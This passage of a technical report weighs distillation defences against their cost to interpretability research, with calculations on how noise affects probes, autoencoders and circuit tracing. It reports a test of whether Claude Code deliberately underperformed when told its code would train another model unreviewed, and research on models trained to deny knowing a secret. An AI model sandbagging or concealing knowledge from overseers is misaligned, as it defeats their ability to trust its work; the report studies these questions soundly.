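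Antidistillation methods are also weaker when a developer releases internals, because they change the choice of tokens but not the teacher's computation. If the server returns the teacher's original logits alongside the poisoned text, the attacker can train on the logits and ignore the chosen tokens. To prevent this, the server would have to alter everything it returns consistently, and a researcher would then be studying a distribution that the model itself doesn't produce.

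### Summaries in place of reasoning

Some services show users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the reasoning itself, which degrades the output severely and systematically. If a summary is a tenth as long as the original, at least nine tenths of the tokens never reach the student. Summaries also leave out the same kinds of detail every time, such as false starts, checks and small calculations. The errors therefore don't average to zero, and a student trained on a million summaries learns to write summaries instead of the full reasoning.

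OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, describes an internal study of how much withholding a teacher model's exact reasoning traces protects its cybersecurity skills from being copied. Every student started from the same pretrained model. One group learned from the teacher's final responses, reasoning summaries and interactions with tools, which users normally see. The other group also learned from the exact reasoning traces. The training tasks covered programming and defensive cybersecurity.

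After supervised fine-tuning (ordinary training on the teacher's examples), the students with exact traces generally did better on cybersecurity benchmarks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. OpenAI then trained the students further with reinforcement learning. After that, exact traces gave an advantage only at the largest inference budget (the amount of computation a student may use for its answers) tested, according to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*. At smaller budgets, the student trained on summaries was ahead.

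In OpenAI's self-reported results, hiding the exact traces made the student worse when it could work on a problem for a long time, which may be the setting that matters most for difficult attacks. When it had less compute for each problem, the student ended up no worse. One possible explanation is that exact traces teach a student to reason at length, which helps only if it has enough compute to finish. OpenAI takes the results as a sign that protecting the reasoning can limit the transfer of skills for cyberattacks, but they support this only for the setting where the student can work for a long time.

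The comparison also measures only what exact traces add, because both kinds of student learned from the teacher's answers and tool use, which summarizing leaves intact. For programming and security work, the tool interactions may be particularly valuable because they record what the teacher tried and what happened.

Summaries protect a model only while its full reasoning stays hidden, and attackers try to extract that reasoning. OpenAI reports that new safeguards cut the average success rate of one type of attack from 54.0% to 0.2% in its own tests. A developer relying on summaries would also have to withhold the activations and logits from the hidden reasoning, since they contain most of what the summary leaves out.

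### Reducing the harvest

Much of the work companies have published so far aims to limit how many answers copiers can collect. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account (own calculation), so a per-account limit would have to be quite strict to make a difference. According to Anthropic, when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

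The February measures apparently included perturbing outputs in some way, or at least plans to do so. The National CIO Review's *Claude AI Model Extraction* lists "model-level countermeasures" that make outputs less useful for illicit training, along with classifiers that detect campaigns and stricter checks on accounts.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reported early evidence that new methods had reduced the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. According to the Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic restricts how reasoning data can move between accounts, uses a two-stage classifier to block attempts to extract reasoning, and acts against persistent abusers with bans, usage caps and charges for blocked requests. None of these measures adds noise to Claude's answers or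 rewrites them, so the reported reduction is evidence for controlling access but does not show whether perturbed outputs would protect a model.

The estimate is also Anthropic's own. According to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*, it is based on the number of reasoning tokens extracted on Anthropic's platform and has not been independently audited. It doesn't measure how good the resulting students are. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body, lists the number of outputs and the computing power available for training among the factors in a student's abilities. If a student's excess error is proportional to $n^{-0.3}$, where $n$ is the amount of data, then losing 90% of the data doubles the error and losing 99% quadruples it (own calculation, with an exponent chosen for illustration).

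Still, limiting the number of outputs $n$ that a copier can collect compares well with adding noise. When errors average out, the error left in the copy depends on $\sigma^2/n$, so cutting $n$ tenfold sets the copier back as much as making the noise 3.2 times stronger, and cutting $n$ a hundredfold has the same effect as making the noise ten times stronger (own calculation). Stronger noise would affect every honest user, while the cut mostly affects accounts that the developer has identified as abusive.

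The protections burden some honest users. Anthropic puts the classifier's false-positive rate below 0.1%, and since September it has charged for some blocked requests. Anthropic's help page *Preserved thinking* explains that new accounts on several models can no longer edit the conversation around a reasoning record, although such edits have legitimate uses. According to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*, some developers had to change their software, and Anthropic says it doesn't know how long the protections will withstand new techniques.

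Some users suspected that Claude gives worse help to people who train other models. Xinya Du tested this by giving Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the same tasks with and without a statement that the code would train a new model. unwire.hk's *Claude Code 獲告知程式碼用於訓練新模型 會故意搞破壞？* (2026) reports that the success rate at speeding up code for graphics processors fell from 92% to 69% in the first round when the instructions also said that nobody would review the output. In a larger repeat, the gap narrowed and was statistically inconclusive. Claude Code fixed a planted bug in all 81 runs of a second task. The study didn't distil a model, so it gives no evidence on whether any safeguard makes Claude's outputs worse as training data.

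Copiers may also move to another provider. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports claims from anonymous sources that Anthropic's restrictions pushed Chinese laboratories towards OpenAI's models, whose defences they considered looser. No public technical records confirm these claims. If they are true, part of the reduction that Anthropic measured came from copiers collecting their data elsewhere.

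## What interpretability methods lose to noise and rounding

A developer that perturbs activations and gradients to slow down people copying its model also degrades the data of the researchers it wants to help. How much these researchers lose depends largely on how many prompts they draw their conclusions from. Independent noise can average out when a researcher uses 100,000 statements to estimate how a model represents truth, but there is far less to average when the researcher wants to know whether the model was lying in one particular reply.

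The effect also depends on where the noise enters. If the server adds noise only to the copy of the activations and gradients it releases, the model still computes with exact values and writes the same text. Noise in the forward pass, the computation that turns a prompt into an output, reaches every later layer and can change the text. Researchers sometimes add such noise on purpose. In causal tracing, they add it to the model's representation of certain words until the model answers wrongly, then restore exact activations one at a time to see which bring back the right answer. Rounding the weights produces a slightly different model, which the researcher can observe exactly. A developer that wants to hide its model would add noise to the released copy, but most published experiments concern noise in the forward pass or rounded weights.

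### Linear probes

A linear probe reduces an activation vector to one number, its position along a learned direction. Suppose this number has a standard deviation of 1 among true statements and also among false ones, and the two averages are 4 apart. If both distributions are normal, a dividing line halfway between the averages classifies 97.7% of statements correctly. When the server adds independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every coordinate, the probe's number gets noise of the same size, and the accuracy becomes

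$$\Phi\left(\frac{2}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\right).$$

This is 92.1% for $\sigma = 1$ and 73.6% for $\sigma = 3$. At the worst-case noise of 680 for record-level privacy, it is 50.1%. (The figures in this subsection are own calculations unless a source is named.)

If the activations vary about equally in all directions, noise with $\sigma = 1$ is as strong as the signal, yet the probe loses fewer than six percentage points. The noise spreads over thousands of directions, and the probe picks up only the part along one of them.

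Real probes often separate classes more widely than this. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) reports a median accuracy of 99.9% for probes on a fully trained language model. If the classes are normally distributed, their averages are about 6.2 standard deviations apart, and accuracy would be 98.6% with noise of $\sigma = 1$ and 83.6% with $\sigma = 3$.

The researcher first has to learn the direction from labelled examples, and here averaging works well. Assume a spread of 1 in each of $d$ directions and $N$ statements, half of them true. The difference between the two average activations then has a random error with a typical length of

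$$2\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{N}}.$$

With $d = 4{,}096$ and no noise, a researcher needs 100,000 statements to estimate the direction to within about 6 degrees. At $\sigma = 3$, they need a million for the same precision. They can also subtract the known noise variance from the measured spread to calculate that the probe would be 97.7% accurate on exact activations. So at $\sigma = 3$ they can still establish that the model represents truth, and how clearly, but they will misjudge about one in four individual statements.

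Numerical rounding in normal operation does much less harm. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) varied the precision and batch size at which models ran, which slightly changes their activations. In 1,392 tests on prompts, using a probe under a different setting from the one it was trained under changed its accuracy by at most 0.47 percentage points. On text the models generated, accuracy changed in 74% of the tests, by up to 2.35 points, because rounding sometimes led a model to pick a different token and then continue with different text. Noise added only to a released copy of the activations can't change what the model writes.

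Probes also work on models with rounded weights. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports accuracies of at least 80% on every natural-language test for models of 7 to 8 billion weights, using the best layer for each. This shows that the information survives in a rounded model, but not that it would survive in rounded copies of the activations. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) comes closer to testing that by rounding activations only after the model has computed them. The separation between different prompts' vectors fell slightly at 8 bits and clearly at 4.

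### Applying a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder measures how far an activation extends along each direction in its dictionary, and in the simplest design a feature counts as active if the result exceeds a threshold. If the directions have length 1, each measurement gets noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. In a dictionary of 65,536 directions, the noise alone activates on average about 88 features per token at a threshold of $3\sigma$, and about 2 at $4\sigma$ (own calculation). Overlap between the directions makes false features appear in clusters but doesn't change their average number.

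The harm from false features depends on how many features are normally active. *How Small Can We Go?* (Yeung, 2026) trained autoencoders that keep 32 features on every token, and *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested settings of 32, 64 and 128. With 32 genuine features, false ones would outnumber them almost three to one at the lower threshold but make up only about 6% of the total at the higher one. The higher threshold also hides weak features. A feature with a strength of $3\sigma$ passes a threshold of $4\sigma$ only 16% of the time.

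Strong features remain detectable under a lot of noise. Suppose an activation of length 64 is the sum of 32 equally strong features at right angles, each with a strength of about 11. With noise as strong as the signal ($\sigma = 1$), a threshold of 4 practically always detects them. With $\sigma = 3$, the threshold has to rise to 12, and each feature passes only 41% of the time (own calculation). Real features vary widely in strength, so even at $\sigma = 1$ the researcher would usually miss features weaker than about a third of the average.

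Many autoencoders have no threshold and simply keep the strongest features on each token. Noise can't increase the number of active features in these autoencoders, but each false feature it activates displaces a genuine one. Huang and colleagues studied displacement with paraphrases instead of noise. When they reworded a text without changing its meaning, the features closest to the cutoff dropped out 94.1% of the time and those farthest from it 0.6%. Rare features were the most fragile. They stayed active after rewording 64.5% of the time when the autoencoder kept 32 features, but only 49.7% when it kept 128, even though it reconstructed activations more accurately with 128. Noise would probably displace the same features, which would be a serious loss because researchers build large dictionaries mainly to find rare ones.

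### Training a dictionary on perturbed activations

Training an autoencoder uses millions of activations, so noise should matter less in training than when the autoencoder is applied. Yeung tested this with activations from GPT-2 Small on 20 million tokens, training one autoencoder on exact values and others on altered copies, then comparing them all on exact activations. A feature of the first autoencoder counted as recovered if the autoencoder trained on altered copies had a feature whose activations correlated with it above 0.9.

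| Change to the training run | Features recovered |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Smallest possible change to one value in a million | 70.5% |
| Rounding to a 16-bit format | 60.6% |
| Rounding to 4 bits after standardizing each coordinate | 38.0% |
| Exact data, different random seed | 23.0% |
| Rounding to 4 bits with one scale per token | 15.6% |

Training an autoencoder is unstable, so tiny differences can lead it to a different dictionary. The practically invisible change could therefore cause the 30-point loss without removing a third of the data's content. Also, most of the missing features had shifted rather than disappeared, since lowering the required correlation to 0.7 raised recovery from 70.5% to 89.8%.

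Yeung therefore compares each format with the effect of changing the random seed. By that standard, 4-bit rounding is acceptable if one standardizes each coordinate first. Without this step, it does worse than a new seed. Training for ten times as long raised agreement between seeds to 42.3% but didn't help. Linear probes and steering the model by adding a direction to its activations led to mostly the same conclusions about which formats work.

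Rounding with one scale per token fails because a few coordinates are much larger than the rest. The largest value sets the step size, so most of the small values round to zero. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, found the same problem with rounding in the forward pass. They rounded the activations at one layer and compared the damage with that from Gaussian noise of the same size. The noise preserved far more of the models' ability to copy and look up earlier tokens, because it leaves a small value correct on average, whereas rounding sets it to zero. A developer choosing between the two should not assume that errors of equal size do equal harm to research.

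None of these experiments used noise strong enough to protect weights. The strongest random noise that Yeung added was 1% as long as the activation vector, while stopping simple regression on one layer for a million tokens takes noise about 16 times as strong as the signal. A feature of strength 11 that appears on one in 1,000 tokens appears 100,000 times in 100 million tokens. Averaging those activations gives its direction to within about 1 degree at $\sigma = 1$ and about 16 degrees at $\sigma = 16$ (own calculation). But the autoencoder has to discover which tokens contain the feature while it learns the direction, and at $\sigma = 16$ the feature is weaker than the noise on each of those tokens. Training may therefore fail at much lower noise than averaging does.

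Rounding does less harm after the features have been found. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries whose features could only be on or off. A language model could explain the average feature at least as well as one from an ordinary dictionary, although reconstruction got worse and the advantage disappeared when features were weighted by how often they were active. A server could therefore run its own autoencoder on exact activations and release only which features were on, but the researcher would then depend on the developer's choice of dictionary.

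### When the model itself is rounded

The most detailed measurements of damage to individual features come from rounded weights. Rounded models are usually checked by their perplexity. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, June 2026) tested Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B by applying the same autoencoder to each model before and after its weights were rounded. A feature counted as surviving if its activations in the two versions correlated above 0.9 on the same text.

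| Bits per weight | Features surviving, Pythia | Features surviving, Gemma | Change in Gemma's perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3% | 99.1% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 86.3% | 81.3% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 62.4% | 51.3% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 38.0% | 27.7% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 14.5% | 12.4% | +46.1% |

At 7 bits, Gemma's perplexity improved, but almost a fifth of its features no longer matched their originals. Most of these features were distorted but not lost. Even at 6 bits, every active feature still correlated with its original at 0.5 or more. In the quarter of features with the highest peak activations, 92% survived 6-bit rounding, compared with 5% in the quarter with the lowest.

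The improvement in perplexity is somewhat doubtful because Gemma's perplexity before rounding was unusually high for a model of its size, at 459 when Duan split the text into short blocks and 46 with longer context. A missing start-of-text marker may explain this; Sathyanarayanan and Xu insert one in every test of Gemma. The broader claim that perplexity understates damage is better supported. When Sathyanarayanan and Xu rounded the inputs of every linear layer to 4 bits, with the best settings they found, perplexity rose by 6 to 16% and the share of factual questions answered correctly from memory fell by 10 to 23%.

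Duan's figures probably overstate how much interpretability methods would lose from rounding a released copy. Yeung also applied an unchanged autoencoder to rounded values but rounded only the stored activations. At 6 bits, 99.9% of features kept a correlation above 0.9. The models and dictionaries differ, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, but the gap between 99.9% and Duan's 51 to 62% is large. A plausible reason is that rounding the weights adds errors in every layer, which later layers process further, while a released copy is rounded only once.

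Coarser analyses detect fewer effects of rounding. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (Singh and Sajjad, 2025) compared several models at 4 and 8 bits with the originals and found no drastic change. For example, the number of neurons that stay close to zero across a whole dataset remained about the same, but this can happen even if individual neurons respond to different tokens.

Explanations that combine many features may be the most fragile. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) studies small rounded models that can still use rare words but can no longer define them. It hypothesizes that single features remain usable after blurring while their combinations fail. A researcher's errors in reading features compound in the same way. If an explanation needs ten features and the researcher reads each correctly 95% of the time, all ten are right only about 60% of the time (own calculation,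 assuming independent errors).

### Attribution and circuits

Circuit tracing looks for the small set of components and connections that produces a particular behaviour. The direct method is activation patching, in which the researcher replaces one activation with its value from another prompt and measures how the output changes. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this takes one intervention per candidate connection, which requires a lot of computation in a large network. Edge attribution patching estimates the effects with less computation. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes it as gradient-based attribution.

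Let $g$ be the gradient of the output with respect to a component's activation, and $\Delta a$ the difference between its activations on two prompts. The estimated effect of patching is $g \cdot \Delta a$. If the gradient carries noise $v$ and the difference carries noise $u$, the researcher computes

$$(g+v)\cdot(\Delta a+u) = g\cdot\Delta a + g\cdot u + v\cdot\Delta a + v\cdot u.$$

If $u$ and $v$ are independent with mean zero, and have standard deviations $\sigma_u$ and $\sigma_v$ on each of $d$ coordinates, the error has mean zero and variance

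$$\sigma_u^2\lVert g\rVert^2 + \sigma_v^2\lVert\Delta a\rVert^2 + d\,\sigma_u^2\sigma_v^2.$$

The last term is the sum of $d$ products of noise with noise, so it grows with the width of the layer.

Circuit researchers often use pairs of prompts that differ in a single name, which makes $\Delta a$ small. Suppose $\Delta a$ is a tenth as long as the activation, $d$ is 4,096, and the server adds noise as strong as the signal to both activations and gradients. The standard deviation of the error is then 31% of $\lVert g\rVert\lVert\Delta a\rVert$, the largest effect the component could have. On one pair of prompts, a component would stand out only if its gradient lined up unusually well with $\Delta a$. Averaging over 1,000 pairs reduces the standard deviation to 1% (own calculation), so the researcher could still find a circuit that the model uses generally.

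Averaging doesn't remove the noise if the researcher takes absolute values first, because positive and negative values can then no longer cancel. A component with no effect would seem to have about 25% of the maximum effect, however many prompts are averaged (own calculation).

Searching many components at once adds false discoveries. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses sparse autoencoder features as components. With exact activations, only features that differ between the two prompts receive a score, about 10,700 to 31,100 per example. With noise, even features inactive on both prompts can receive one. Among 31,100 features with no real effect, about 84 would score more than three standard deviations from zero by chance (own calculation).

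A server can avoid most of these errors by doing the patching itself with exact activations and adding noise only to the result. If each released logit has noise of 0.1, the change in a logit difference between two runs has noise of 0.2 (own calculation), regardless of the network's width. If the researcher instead sends a noisy released activation back to the server to patch in, every later layer processes its noise.

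*Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (Florencio and Barton, 2025) compares the ordinary GPT-2 Small with a deliberately scrambled model of the same design, trained from scratch with randomly renumbered tokens. Both models had to name the recipient at the end of sentences in which one person gives something to another. In the ordinary model, patching pointed to a few words and layers, and the answer was largely fixed by layer 8. In the scrambled model, the same path was visible but more diffuse, and layers 9 to 11 kept changing the result. Florencio and Barton conclude that scrambling makes fine-grained analysis harder but leaves the coarse circuit intact.

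The scrambling probably didn't cause this difference. A model trained from scratch begins with random vectors for all tokens, so renumbering the tokens gives it essentially the same learning problem. The two models also had different training data and random starting points, either of which could make a circuit more diffuse. Isolating the effect of scrambling would require a third model, trained like the scrambled one but with the usual numbering. The patching results are also averages over only eight prompts. All the activations were exact, so the study doesn't measure the effect of noise.

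### Explanations of single decisions

AUTOLYCUS, the extraction attack by Oksuz and colleagues, directly tests noise on released values, though these are explanations rather than activations. The attack uses two common kinds of explanation. LIME approximates a model near one input with a simple linear model and reports which ranges of the input's features support the decision. SHAP scores each feature's contribution. The attacker uses these explanations to choose new queries close to the model's decision boundaries, then trains a copy on the answers.

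Oksuz and colleagues added noise to the boundaries that LIME reports, scaled to how far those boundaries moved when some training records were removed. At $\varepsilon = 1$, drawing new noise for each query made the attacker's copies of the model better, because the varied explanations led the attacker to explore more of the input space. Noise that stayed the same across queries also helped the attacker slightly. Rounding the model's confidence scores had no effect, because the attack uses only labels and explanations.

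Much stronger noise could stop the attack, but Oksuz and colleagues report that it harms the explanations more than the extraction and that it made some boundaries mathematically impossible. They expect the same problem with SHAP, where noise can change the order of the most important features. The attacker's mistakes would average out over many queries, while a customer who asks about one decision could be told the wrong reason. Oksuz and colleagues didn't test how useful the noisy explanations were to people, so the size of the harm is uncertain. Their attack is also unusually tolerant of errors because it needs only a rough guide to where the boundaries are.

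Other researchers have added noise while computing explanations. The survey *SoK* (2023), on fairness, interpretability and privacy, describes a method that fits private linear explanations to a model's decisions. In tests on tables, text and images, the explanations got worse as the privacy guarantee became stricter. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) points out that adding fresh noise each time also changes the explanation for the same decision, which gives users a reason to distrust all the explanations.

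Private training, by contrast, changes the model and leaves the released explanations exact. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* cites Saifullah and colleagues, who found that differentially private training severely reduced the fidelity of explanations across many kinds of model and data. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks through explanations, cites evidence that practical settings can substantially damage both accuracy and explanations. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) reports that explanations from private and ordinary models are largely uncorrelated.

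The private and non-private models learned different things, so faithful explanations of them should differ, and a lack of correlation doesn't show that the private model's explanations are wrong. Explanations should be tested on whether they predict their own model's behavior, for instance when the features ranked as important are removed.

*Explanations Leak* (2026) found that private training had limited effect on counterfactual explanations. On a dataset of brain recordings, the distance between an input and its counterfactual stayed between 5.78 and 6.22 in one set of private models. But this distance measures only the size of the suggested change, not whether the change gives a person the right reason. *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* (2024) found that privately fine-tuned models stayed accurate and their explanations leaked much less about training records, but it left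 the quality of those explanations to later work.

### One response against a million queries

A copier can average out the noise over all their queries, while a researcher who studies one response has only the values for that response. This suggests that any noise the researcher can tolerate is too weak to stop the copier. To test this, the table shows results for the probe from the start of this section and the least-squares attack on a square layer with 4,096 inputs.

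| Noise per coordinate | Probe accuracy, one token | Probe accuracy, average of 100 tokens | Error in copied weights after a million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.1% | 97.7% | 6.4% |
| 3 | 73.6% | 97.2% | 19% |
| 16 | 55.0% | 85.5% | 100% |

(Own calculation. It assumes that the researcher knows the right direction, that averaging over tokens removes only the server's noise, and that the copier sees exact inputs and noisy outputs.)

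At a noise level of 3, the researcher is wrong about a quarter of the time when judging from a single token, but the copier still gets a fairly good estimate of the weights. However, a response usually has many tokens, and some properties, such as whether the model is trying to deceive the user, may last throughout. At a noise level of 16, the researcher can still judge such a property correctly 85.5% of the time, while the copier learns almost nothing useful from a million tokens, because the researcher needs only one number and the copier needs nearly 17 million weights.

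This advantage depends on a strict query limit. If the copier can collect 100 million tokens, the error in the weights falls to 10% (own calculation). The researcher also has to learn the direction from noisy data. At this noise level, a million independent labelled examples give an estimate within about 27 degrees of the true direction, which lowers the accuracy to about 83%.

Consistent noise makes the asymmetry between researchers and copiers worse. With fresh noise, a researcher studying one response can send the same prompt nine times and average the results to reduce the noise from 3 to 1, which raises the probe's accuracy on one token from 73.6% to 92.1%. Consistent noise prevents this averaging but barely affects a copier who sends a million different prompts.

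Some methods already average within a response. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained language models to use a secret, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. They then gave evidence from inside each model to a second model, which had to guess the secret. One of their methods ranks the features of a sparse autoencoder by

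$$\left(\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} a_f(i)\right)\log\frac{1}{d_f},$$

where $S$ is a set of selected tokens, $a_f(i)$ is the activation of feature $f$ on token $i$, and $d_f$ measures how often the feature is active in general.

Averaging over the tokens in $S$ would reduce the noise, but the second factor would partly undo this because it favours rare features. A feature active on one in 10,000 tokens gets four times the weight of one active on one in ten. Noise activates all directions in the dictionary about equally often, including the many rare ones, so false features would tend to get high weights (own calculation). The logit lens, another of their methods, converts an activation from a middle layer into scores for possible next tokens. It works on one position at a time, and with a vocabulary of 32,000, noise alone would raise the score of about one token by more than four standard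 deviations (own calculation).

Both methods helped the second model guess the secrets, but the most effective technique in every setting was to write the beginning of the model's answer and let the model continue. This technique doesn't require reading activations, so adding noise to them would not affect it.
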